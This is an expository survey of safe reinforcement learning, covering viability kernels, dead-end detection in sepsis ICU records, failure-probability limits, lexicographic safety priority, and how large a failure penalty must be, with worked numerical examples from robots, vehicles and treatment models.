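Suppose each braking command of the grid vehicle has a 1% chance of doing nothing. From any state in which the vehicle is moving, it will hit the wall if enough commands in a row do nothing. If the kernel includes only states with a failure probability of exactly zero, it shrinks from 25 states to the 7 in which the vehicle stands still.

The lowest achievable failure probability is more useful here. At speed 4 with 6 free cells, the vehicle has to brake successfully four times in a row, so it has a 3.9% chance of crashing. With 10 free cells, it can survive any single failed command, and the chance drops to 0.06%. Outside the original kernel, the failure probability is still 1. A limit of 5% recovers all 25 states, while a limit of 2.5% removes the two in which the vehicle has exactly enough room to stop from speed 3 or 4.

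These two states are fragile because only one action keeps the vehicle in the kernel. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions. In a grid world with a fenced cliff, a larger bonus moved the most likely path further from the edge, where more actions were safe, though the agent took longer to reach its target. The paths were also more robust when the researchers added random errors to the actions. A designer can therefore get some safety margin without knowing the exact error rate.

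For a robot that has to keep walking, a limit on the failure probability needs a time horizon. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at every step on a flat floor, it falls with a probability of 1.0% over 10,000 steps and 9.5% over 100,000, and is certain to fall eventually. Over an unlimited horizon, the failure probability is therefore the same on the flat floor as at the top of the stairs. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by fixing a horizon $T$ and a tolerance $\delta$. Their kernel contains the states from which some policy avoids failure up to step $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The designer has to choose $T$ and $\delta$ together, since with $\delta=5\%$ the flat floor belongs to the kernel for 10,000 steps but not for 100,000.

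Doctors treating severe infections rarely have a risk-free choice either. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, illustrates this with a small model. One treatment saves the patient with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to an intermediate state, from which the patient survives with probability 0.8. The other leads to that state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. The first treatment gives the highest survival probability, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Survival is therefore possible but not certain, so the patient is outside the strict kernel. Gross uses a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, to find the highest possible survival probability in a much larger model built from about 17,000 patient records.

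### Learning from hospital records

All these calculations need the transition probabilities. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to find unrecoverable states without them. They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. For every four hours, the records contained 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

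Dead-end discovery trains two neural networks without discounting. The first receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its value $Q_D(s,a)$ is minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$. A state is unrecoverable exactly when this value is −1 for every treatment. The second network receives +1 for recovery and estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery. As long as every case ends in recovery or death, exact values from the first network would make the second redundant, so the second mainly serves as a check on errors.

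Fatemi and colleagues also use these values to limit how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. The probability of choosing $a$ must be at most $1+Q_D(s,a)$, so if a treatment has an 80% chance of making death unavoidable, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Identifying dangerous treatments is easier than finding the best one, because records can show that a treatment often ends badly even if nobody ever tried the best one.

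The networks' estimates for real patients were too inexact to use a value of −1 as the test for a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues instead took the median value over the 25 treatments and raised a red flag when it was −0.25 or lower in the first network and 0.75 or lower in the second. A red flag therefore means an estimated risk of death of at least 25% under a middling choice of treatment. That threshold is far below certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

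The test set contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. About 92 of those who died (32.6%) stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with about 13 survivors (0.5%), so long-lasting flags separated the groups well. Earlier flags were less reliable. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered an unavoidable decline up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If both rates apply to the whole test set, about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived were flagged, and the 5 survivors' decline was clearly avoidable.

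The estimates typically began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, when doctors were also sharply increasing the doses. Of the patients with enough data around their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a looser warning), 77 survived and 74 died. The first flag therefore seems to mark a dangerous period in which treatment can still matter. A warning at that point is probably more useful to a doctor than one that comes only once nothing can help.

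### A version based on CVaR

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extended the method by estimating the full distribution of outcomes and flagging patients by that distribution's CVaR. It also added a conservative penalty, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that the data don't cover. In hourly records of 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died, the extended method raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average.

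Some of this lead time probably comes from a stricter alarm threshold. The outcome is either death or survival, so the formula from the previous section applies: if $p$ is the probability of death, CVaR is $\min(1,p/\alpha)$. In a grid-world test, Killian and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ and a threshold of −0.5 for the new method, which corresponds to a death probability of 5%, against a threshold of −0.15, or 15%, for the old one. The new method gave its warning three steps earlier on average, but lowering the old threshold would also have produced earlier warnings. (The networks only approximate the two-valued distribution, so these conversions are not exact.)

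A better test is the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. The area rose from 0.66 to 0.79, so the new method distinguishes the groups better. But adding only the conservative penalty to the old method gave 0.77, as did estimating the full distribution without the penalty. CVaR therefore seems to explain little of the gain. The new method also flagged survivors earlier, by about as much as it did patients who died.

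### Learning the kernel for vehicles and robots

Wang and Zhang apply the backward passes used on the grid to recorded data. For each pass, they train a network to predict whether a recorded move avoids failure and ends in a state that survived the previous pass. They test this on 200,000 recorded moves of a simulated car that drives at constant speed around a circular obstacle. The car cannot brake, so if it is pointing at the obstacle and too close, it will crash however it steers.

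The network wrongly accepted 0.42% of the states outside the kernel and wrongly rejected 0.62% of those inside. An earlier method, FISOR, accepted no states outside the kernel in this test but rejected 5.5% of those inside. The new method took 46 seconds. A method of similar accuracy took about 50 minutes and also needed the car's equations of motion.

Wrong rejections are particularly troublesome here because the procedure never restores a removed state, and later passes may then remove the states that depended on it. Wang and Zhang counter this by protecting states from which the recorded car drove on safely. They also keep a state only if they estimate that at least 10% of the recorded actions there lead to safety. If the only escape is a manoeuvre that the recorded drivers almost never tried, the method can discard a state that a skilled driver could survive.

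Eisele and colleagues let the robot collect more data while it learns. They train a model of the robot's movements that also estimates its own uncertainty, and they treat uncertain regions as failures. They then train a safety filter within the model, which replaces dangerous actions with the nearest action it classifies as safe. The robot explores under this filter, and the new data reduce the uncertainty, so the next filter can permit more actions. On a simulated two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole, this approach cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. The cart failed at most once in each training run. The filter's safety still depends on the model being accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low.

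### False alarms, missed detections and the help available

A missed detection lets the agent pass the last point at which it could have avoided failure. A false alarm does less harm at first, since it only closes off a useful route, but it can also cause damage if the response is drastic. For example, a humanoid that drops to the floor whenever its fall predictor fires will sometimes drop when it was not about to fall.

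Medical records make both kinds of error hard to count. *medR* (2026) notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best care. Survival after a flag proves that the state was recoverable, even if the patient lived only because a doctor reacted in time, but a patient who dies may also have been treatable. In a simulator, researchers can settle whether a state was recoverable by restarting from it and trying other actions, which is impossible with patients.

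A more basic objection is that whether a state is unrecoverable depends on what the model allows. The vehicle 8 metres from the wall cannot brake in time, but it may be able to steer into a free lane. On a wet road that halves its braking power, it would need 20 metres to stop instead of 10. The rover in the sand is at a dead end only if no second rover can pull it out. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, the 25 treatments cover only fluids and vasopressors, so a patient whom surgery could save might still appear unrecoverable. Their definition of death also includes cases in which doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, so some patients may count as unrecoverable partly because someone had already decided that they were.

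Whether a state is recoverable depends on the controller, but the concept is still useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) defines a state as recoverable if a given backup policy can, with high probability, bring the system back to a known safe set within $N$ steps. A better controller might save the system from other states too, but the designer knows which controller the claim relies on.

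Leaving an action or a source of help out of the model can only shrink the kernel, because any plan that works without it still works when it is available. The resulting errors are false alarms, in which safe states are marked as unsafe. Counting on help that may not arrive can hide real dangers. If a technician reaches the inspection robot in time on only half of the nights, the designer should include that 50% chance in the transition probabilities instead of modeling rescue as an action the robot can always choose.

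## Choosing an objective: limit the failure probability, minimise it first, or put a price on it

Even an agent that avoids unrecoverable states takes some risk with most useful actions. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that a controller generally cannot guarantee a system's safety when random disturbances are unbounded. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit.

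The designer can limit the failure probability and maximise the return within that limit, or minimise the failure probability first and use the return only to break ties. A third option is to subtract a fixed penalty $D$ from the return for each failure and maximise the expected result. The table applies all three to the stairs (10 units of time, 4% chance of falling) and the ramp (14 units, 2% chance).

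| Objective | Stairs | Ramp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5% | 10 | 14 | stairs |
| Limit of 3% | over the limit | 14 | ramp |
| Limit of 1% | over the limit | over the limit | none |
| Failure probability first | 4% | 2% | ramp |
| Price of 100 per fall | 14 | 16 | stairs |
| Price of 300 per fall | 22 | 20 | ramp |

The break-even price is 200 per fall, at which both routes cost 18. The ramp takes 4 more units of time per trip and prevents 0.02 falls, which is 4/0.02 = 200 units of time for each fall prevented.

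### Limiting the failure probability

With $V^\pi$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $\rho^\pi$ for its failure probability, the first objective is

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s_0)\le\omega.$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, which has one quantity to optimise and a limit on another. Geibel and Wysotzki showed that an agent can learn $\rho$ the same way it learns $V$, using a second signal, separate from the reward, that is 1 when an episode ends in a failure state and 0 otherwise. As with the signal for deaths in dead-end discovery, its average undiscounted total is the failure probability. If the total were discounted by 0.9 per step, a certain fall after 20 steps would count as a 12% risk.

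The agent keeps two estimates for each action, the return $Q$ and the failure probability $\bar Q$, and chooses the action with the highest $\xi Q-\bar Q$. The weight $\xi$ starts at 0, so the agent first learns the policy with the lowest failure probability. If that policy's failure probability exceeds the limit $\omega$, no policy can meet it. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps, relearning each time, until the failure probability exceeds the limit. For the two routes with a 3% limit, it starts with the ramp and switches to the stairs when $\xi$ reaches 1/200. The stairs' 4% failure probability is over the limit, so it settles on the ramp.

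Geibel and Wysotzki first tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with failure states along two edges. One goal was right beside the failure states and the other was in the far corner. Moves went in a wrong direction 21% of the time, reaching a goal gave a reward of 1, and the discount factor was 0.9. They set the risk limit to $\omega=0.13$ for every starting cell. The minimum-risk policy had an average value of 0.442. The maximum-value policy reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two cells. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$ with a policy between the two that stayed within the limit in every cell. The grid is an easy test, since even the safest policy's average value is less than 4% below the maximum.

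Applying the limit in every state is stricter than applying it only at the start. If a sensor fails on 1% of nights, a 3% limit at the start allows a policy under which the robot always falls on those nights. A limit in every state rules this out, but may be impossible to satisfy if some states have no safe action.

The second experiment involved a tank that feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. The controller sets the outflow 16 times, ideally to 0.8, while the inflow varies at random. The run fails if the tank level leaves a permitted range. With the failure probability limited to 10%, the learned controller's total squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier optimisation method by Li and colleagues. With a 20% limit, the figures were 0.0076 and 0.0123.

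The comparison favours the learned controller, which could observe the tank level, while the older method fixed all 16 outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki also trained a controller that couldn't observe the level. It beat the older method at the 20% limit, with 0.0104, but did worse at the 10% limit, with 0.0622. Much of the improvement therefore came from feedback. In a harder version that also limited the chemical concentrations, the lowest failure probability they reached was 6.2%, so their method would have found no solution for a 5% limit.

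The tank also shows why Geibel and Wysotzki rejected variance and worst-case criteria. The reward depends only on the outflow, so a controller that always chooses 0.8 gets a perfect return in every run. The variance is therefore zero and the worst-case return is perfect, however often the tank overflows. When they ran a risk-sensitive algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch on the task, it learned essentially this policy whether they set it to seek or avoid risk.

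A failure penalty in the reward would fix that problem. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then wouldn't know what failure probability would result. They also find it inappropriate for a plant's return to include the cost of an explosion when human lives are at stake.

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because any limit above zero also allows some deaths in exchange for output. The algorithm produces the exchange rate. When both criteria use the same discount factor, maximising $\xi V-\rho$ is equivalent to subtracting $1/\xi$ from the return at each failure. A limit is still more practical in one respect, because a regulator can set one without knowing anything about the plant's profits, and nobody has to defend a figure for the value of a life. This makes it the natural choice when failures harm people who have no share in the gains.

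### Lotteries and deliberate failures

The robot has a 2% chance of falling on the ramp, and the limit allows 3%. If it tosses a coin each night, taking the stairs on heads and the ramp on tails, its overall chance of falling is exactly 3% and it needs only 12 units of time on average. The best policy under a limit often chooses at random between deterministic policies in this way. Otsubo's solution to shortest-path problems with a limit on the failure probability does the same.

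Over a year the coin-tossing robot keeps to the limit, but on half of its nights it takes a route that an inspector would reject. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly because these make the agent predictable. In this example, that restriction adds 2 units of time per night.

Some limits also require the agent to remember its past. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that safety costs over a whole run exceed a budget, and its policies may depend on the trajectory as well as the current state. With an absorbing failure state, the agent doesn't need to remember whether it has failed, because it can't have failed if it is still running.

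More seriously, a limit can make it worthwhile to fail on purpose. Suppose the ramp is the only route, and the robot can end its round at once by throwing itself to the floor. If the objective counts only time, the best policy under a 3% limit does this on about 1% of nights, which lowers the average time from 14 to 13.86.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, found this behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to succeed with a probability of at least 60%. Under the standard policy, the robot gave up on some deliveries to save energy and took a long, safe route for the rest. Their remedy, ignoring the cost of failed runs, reduced the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7.

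The new objective removes the benefit of failing but doesn't reward extra safety. In the smallest example, an honest attempt costs 1 and succeeds half the time, deliberate failure costs nothing, and the required success probability is 25%. Under the standard objective, the only optimal policy is to toss a coin between trying and deliberately failing. Under the new objective, always trying ties with the coin toss. The new objective counts only enough successful runs to reach the required 25%, starting with those that cost least, so further successes don't affect it. A designer who uses it should break ties in favour of the policy more likely to succeed.

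### Minimising the failure probability first

Giving failure an infinite cost, to express that no failure is acceptable, works when some policy avoids failure completely, because only such policies then have a finite expected cost. When every policy has some chance of failing, as with the rover that had no detour, they all have an infinite expected cost, whether they fail one time in a million or almost always.

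Kolobov and colleagues therefore distinguish three classes of problems. In the first, the agent can avoid dead ends from its starting state, and minimising expected cost works. In the second, dead ends are unavoidable but carry a finite penalty. In the third, they are unavoidable and the penalty is infinite; the example is climbing Mount Everest, where the climbers put no finite value on their lives. For this third class, they prefer the policy with the higher probability of reaching the goal, and break ties by choosing the policy with the lower average cost over successful runs.

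The solution has two stages. The first computes the highest achievable goal probability $P^*(s)$ for every state, as in the search for dead ends. The second keeps only the actions that achieve it and replaces each transition probability with its frequency among successful runs,

$$\frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$

For example, suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where success is certain, and with probability 0.1 to a state where the probability of success is 0.5. Then $P^*(s)=0.95$, and among successful runs the action leads to these states with probabilities 0.947 and 0.053. The adjusted problem has no dead ends, so ordinary value iteration can find the policy with the lowest expected cost.

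This method ignores the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a variant called minimum cost given maximum probability, which also counts the cost of a failed run until the goal becomes unreachable.

Kolobov and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching the goal, which can differ from minimising the probability of failure. An inspection robot whose first priority is to avoid falling would stay on its charger, because it doesn't fall there, but it has to leave if its first priority is to finish its round.

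Strict priority also has a basis in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that if preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms, utility becomes a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. Such objectives are called lexicographic.

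Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom named "Safety First", under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble without it. Outcomes are then scored with two numbers, one for safety and one for reward, and safety is compared first. This strict priority also avoids the random choices that a limit on failure probability can require, because Kolobov and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal.

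*LPPG-RL* (2025) applies strict priority to neural networks. It restricts each policy update to directions compatible with the higher-priority objectives, and safety is usually the highest priority.

The main objection to strict priority is that it allows any increase in cost for a tiny gain in safety. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, imagine a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The further upstream they start swimming, the smaller the chance that the current carries them over the falls. A bridge is 10,000 metres away, and under strict priority they must walk all the way to it, even if a much shorter walk would make swimming almost perfectly safe. Freire and Delgado prove that the extra cost can be arbitrarily large and the gain in goal probability arbitrarily small.

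The objection is even stronger when the designer has to estimate the probabilities. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1.9% one with reasonable confidence takes about 150,000 simulated runs of each policy. With fewer runs, a designer who applies strict priority may choose a much slower route because of noise in the estimates.

Otsubo simulated a robot steering around two obstacles to measure how much giving safety strict priority raises the cost of a run. Over 100,000 runs, a policy that put safety first had 9 collisions, and its successful runs had an average cost of 19.3. A policy that limited the failure probability to 5% reduced this average to 16.1 but had 3,014 collisions. (Its collision rate stayed below 5% mainly because Otsubo's approximation overstates the failure probability.) Otsubo calls the first policy too conservative, but that depends on how much damage a collision does.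 The second policy saves about 108 units of cost for each additional collision, roughly the cost of six successful runs. The first policy is the better choice if a collision does more damage than that, for example by breaking an expensive robot.

A designer can relax strict priority by letting each objective fall short of its best value by a set amount, as in a 2015 method by Wray and colleagues that Shakerinava and colleagues cite. If the lowest achievable failure probability is 2% and the robot may exceed it by one percentage point, the limit is again 3%.

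### Paying a finite price

A finite price suits failures the designer can pay for, such as damage to the company's own robot. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone flying to a concert. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

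The simplest version charges $D$ when the agent enters a dead end and then stops. This can make a hopeful state look worse than a hopeless one. Suppose the only action in a state costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of this state is

$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D=D+\varepsilon,$$

which is more than the cost $D$ of the dead end itself. With $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01.

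Kolobov and colleagues write that raising $D$ can't resolve this paradox, but that is true only because the action's cost in their example rises with $D$. If the cost stays at 1.01, any $D$ above 101 gives the hopeful state the lower cost. Still, whatever $D$ the designer chooses, some problem will contain a state where this paradox arises.

Their repair is to let the agent give up in any state by paying $D$, so that no state costs more than that:

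$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\ \min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, a 1% chance of avoiding a loss of 100 is worth 1, and the attempt costs 1.01, so giving up is right. The repair also makes value iteration converge without a list of dead ends. For the rover at the edge of the sand, the estimated cost of being stuck rises to $D$ and stays there. Crossing then has an expected cost of $1+0.1D$ and the detour costs 5, so the rover drives around the sand if $D$ is above 40.

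Giving up makes sense for a concert, but a robot that is already falling cannot choose to stop. It can only give up beforehand, for example by sitting down and calling a technician. If the penalty for this is the same as for a fall, the robot has too little reason to do it. Suppose both penalties are $D=300$, and a climb takes 10 units of time and has a 90% chance of a fall. The expected cost of climbing is $10 + 0.9 \times 300 = 280$, which is less than 300, so the robot climbs. If the penalty for calling a technician is 40, it stops and calls. A designer should therefore set separate penalties for failing and for giving up safely.

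### When a price gives the same policy as strict priority

Kolobov and colleagues state that every problem has a threshold above which a finite price $D$ selects exactly the same policies as strict priority, because no saving in cost can then make up for a lower goal probability. For the two routes, the threshold is the break-even price of 200.

This is correct for the goal probability but not always for the tie-break. Suppose plan A costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.4. If it doesn't, the agent pays 20 for a last attempt that succeeds one time in six. Plan B costs 6 and succeeds half the time. Both plans have a goal probability of 0.5. Successful runs cost 5 on average under A and 6 under B, so A is preferred under strict priority. With a finite price on failure, the costs that failed runs incur before failing also count, and the average is 13 for A and 6 for B. Since both plans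 fail equally often, raising $D$ can't change this order, and B is preferred at every large price. Freire and Delgado claim full agreement only when some policy is certain to reach the goal.

The difference didn't show up in the 21 planning problems that Kolobov and colleagues tested, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. In each, a penalty of 500 for reaching a dead end produced a policy that was also optimal under strict priority, and finding it this way was at least ten times faster. Raising the penalty to 500 million slowed the calculation by a factor of at most 1.5. This relied on extra routines that recognised most dead ends early. Without them, the solution time rose by orders of magnitude.

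When the penalty for failure is lower, the expected cost is a poor indicator of how often the agent fails. In another example by Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while the other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of $D=4$, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimising expected cost does not favour the action that never fails. The designer can see the difference by computing the chosen policy's failure probability separately, for instance with Geibel and Wysotzki's second value function.

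The same price can lead to different failure rates in different buildings. At 300 per fall, the robot chooses the ramp if the ramp takes 14 units of time. In a building where the ramp takes 20, the stairs cost 22 and the ramp 26, so the robot chooses the stairs and falls twice as often. Freire and Delgado prove that no fixed price guarantees the highest goal probability in every problem, and they count this as a weakness. It is a weakness only if the designer chose the price to achieve a certain level of safety. If a fall really does cost 300, taking the stairs in the second building is the right decision.

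### Trading goal probability against cost

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS (goals with utility-based semantics), is a compromise between minimising the failure probability first and putting a price on failure. It gives each run a bounded utility $u(C)$ that falls as the total cost $C$ rises, and adds a bonus $K$ if the run reaches the goal. Their experiments use $u(C)=e^{-0.1C}$, which lies between 0 and 1. If $K$ is greater than 1, every run that reaches the goal ranks above every run that doesn't, regardless of cost.

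Because $u$ is bounded, the bonus also limits how much goal probability the agent will give up to save costs. A policy with goal probability $P'$ can beat one with a higher goal probability $P$ only if

$$\frac{P'}{P}>\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

For the stairs and the ramp, the ratio is 0.96/0.98 = 48/49. With $K$ at 48 or more, the robot takes the ramp however slow the ramp is. An ordinary failure penalty cannot guarantee this, because at any $D$ the robot takes the stairs if the ramp is slow enough.

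The drawback is that the agent has to keep track of its accumulated cost. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* calls policies that depend on this cost undesirable, although it shows how to compute them. The dependence arises because $u$ flattens as cost grows. Going from a cost of 10 to 14 lowers $e^{-0.1C}$ by 0.121, but going from 50 to 54 lowers it by only 0.002. A robot with a high accumulated cost therefore gives more weight to reaching the goal than one that has just set out.

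Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, compare objectives by whether they guarantee $\alpha$-strong priority. An objective has this property if it never ranks a policy above an alternative when the policy's goal probability is less than $\alpha$ times the alternative's. (This $\alpha$ is not a tail level.) Strict priority has the guarantee for $\alpha=1$. According to the paper, only GUBS and one other known criterion can provide it for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, while a finite price provides it only for $\alpha=0$, where it rules out no policy.

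The guarantee is about ratios of success probabilities, so it is hard to use for reliable robots. In an example by Crispino and colleagues, a traveller who leaves for the airport now arrives in time with probability 0.999, and one who leaves in two hours with probability 0.998. The ratio is 0.99900, so an $\alpha$ of 0.99 allows the later departure even though it doubles the chance of missing the flight. Ruling out the later departure through the bound above would require $K$ to be at least 998. A designer who cares whether a robot fails once or twice in a thousand attempts will find it easier to limit the failure probability directly.

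None of these objectives protects against unusually high-cost successful runs, because limits and prices use average costs. In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021) raise this point against limits on the failure probability and instead minimise nested CVaR or EVaR of the total cost. But they assume that the agent has some chance of reaching the goal from every starting state under every policy, which excludes dead ends. A designer worried about both failures and high-cost successful runs could limit the failure probability and apply CVaR only to the cost of successful runs.

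## Setting the size of the failure penalty

If a fall costs a known amount, a designer willing to accept some falls in exchange for reward can use that amount as the penalty. Many designers want no falls at all, and subtract 100 or 1,000 because it looks large next to the rewards. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that in systems without randomness, any penalty above a certain finite size makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which policies are optimal.

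### How large is large enough

Suppose the agent receives a one-time penalty $D$ when it enters a failure state and no reward afterwards. The value of a state is the highest discounted return the agent can get from there. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues call the value function safe if every policy that achieves it stays inside the kernel and earns as much as any other policy that stays inside.

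The theorem assumes that an agent outside the kernel can put off failure for at most $T$ steps, whatever it does. Any penalty above the following size is then enough:

$$D^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

- $\gamma^T$ is the weight that the agent gives to a penalty $T$ steps away.
- $R_U$ is the highest reward for a single step outside the kernel. Multiplied by the fraction after it, it gives the most that the agent can collect on the way to failure.
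- $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that leads inside. Their difference is the largest immediate gain from leaving.
- $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst state in the kernel for an agent that stays inside.

The proof compares a policy that leaves the kernel at some step with a copy that acts identically until then, but takes a safe action instead and stays inside forever. Both collect the same rewards before that step. From then on, the policy that leaves gets at most $R_{\text{out}}$ immediately, plus $\gamma$ times the rewards outside the kernel minus the discounted penalty. The copy gets at least $R_{\text{in}}+\gamma V_{\min}$. If $D$ is above $D^*$, the copy always gets more, so the policy that leaves cannot be optimal. Policies that stay inside never incur $D$, so its size doesn't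 affect how they rank against each other.

A walking robot that makes 50 decisions per second and hits the floor one second after losing its balance has $T=50$. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the worst safe state it earns nothing, so $V_{\min}=0$. The formula gives $(40.1+1.0)/0.605\approx 68$ with a discount factor of 0.99, and $(9.95+1.11)/0.00515\approx 2{,}150$ with 0.9. The table repeats the calculation for other falling times.

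| Steps from unrecoverable state to failure | $\gamma=0.999$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 | 53 | 68 | 2,150 |
| 100 | 107 | 177 | 418,000 |

An agent with a low discount factor needs a far larger penalty because it discounts distant failures heavily. At $\gamma=0.9$, a penalty of 1,000 due in fifty steps has a discounted value of only about 5, while the discounted rewards collected before the fall could total up to 10. A designer who copies a penalty from another project without checking the discount factor may therefore end up with a robot that falls because the penalty is too small to outweigh those rewards.

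The required penalty also depends on the lowest safe value, $V_{\min}$. If the robot can always earn at least 0.5 per step by staying upright, $V_{\min}$ is 50 at $\gamma=0.99$ and the formula gives a negative number, so the robot needs no penalty.

### Making a smaller penalty sufficient

A designer can reduce the required penalty by applying it earlier. If the designer can recognise that the robot has tipped too far 40 steps before it hits the floor, applying the penalty at that point shortens $T$ from 50 to 10. At $\gamma=0.9$, this lowers the sufficient penalty from about 2,150 to 23. Massiani and colleagues describe this as a new reason to "fail fast".

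A longer planning horizon usually helps as well, but not always. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. They treat time as continuous and weight a reward at time $t$ by $e^{-t/\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ makes the agent more far-sighted. If the fall takes 1 unit of time and crossing the shelf takes 5, the smallest penalty that keeps the robot on the shelf is 59 at $\tau=0.2$ and 4.3 at $\tau=2$. At $\tau=10$ it rises to 5.4, because a far-sighted robot gives more weight to the losses it would take while walking to the far end.

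The task reward can also make the penalty larger than necessary. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that was meant to settle at a set distance from a planet and failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. They computed optimal policies on a grid of 401 × 301 states with $\gamma=0.6$. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the target, any penalty above zero was enough, because failing could never earn anything.

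Giving the reward for being near the target distance at any speed also rewarded satellites that were passing through too fast to be saved, and the required penalty rose to 111. A different reward function, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136 because it made some safe states look worse than failing.

Designers can therefore add positive rewards inside the kernel, or negative ones outside it, without raising the required penalty. Adding negative rewards inside the kernel or positive ones outside it may raise the penalty. Designers rarely know exactly where the kernel ends, but they can often tell that a reward for being in a certain position should also depend on speed.

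The assumption that failure comes within $T$ steps always holds in a deterministic system with finitely many states. It may not hold in smooth continuous models, where a state just outside the kernel may take arbitrarily long to reach failure. In the linear inverted pendulum, a standard model of walking, a robot could take infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that real robots and people don't behave like this, and that in numerical studies a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. This makes a finite $T$ plausible for legged robots, but the designer still has to estimate it.

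### A similar bound for agents that learn a model

The formula needs the true dynamics, which a learning agent doesn't have. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a bound for an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and plans a few steps ahead. In their version, the agent pays $C$ at every step after failure for ever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. If failure follows within $H$ steps, they require

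$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step. For the walking robot at $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.653, which corresponds to a single penalty of 65.3. This is slightly less than 68, and most of the gap is an error. The proof counts the unsafe action as one of the 50 steps to failure, although those steps begin only after it. Counting 51 steps gives 67.0, and the last unit of difference comes from a reward that Massiani and colleagues allow at the moment of failure.

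Thomas and colleagues account for model error by having the model predict a set of possible next states instead of one. As long as the set always contains the true next state, an agent that plans for the worst member never overestimates an action's value. They prove that the agent acts safely in any state where this pessimistic estimate rates at least one action as no worse than earning the lowest reward forever. In unfamiliar states the sets have to be large, so there may be no such action, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

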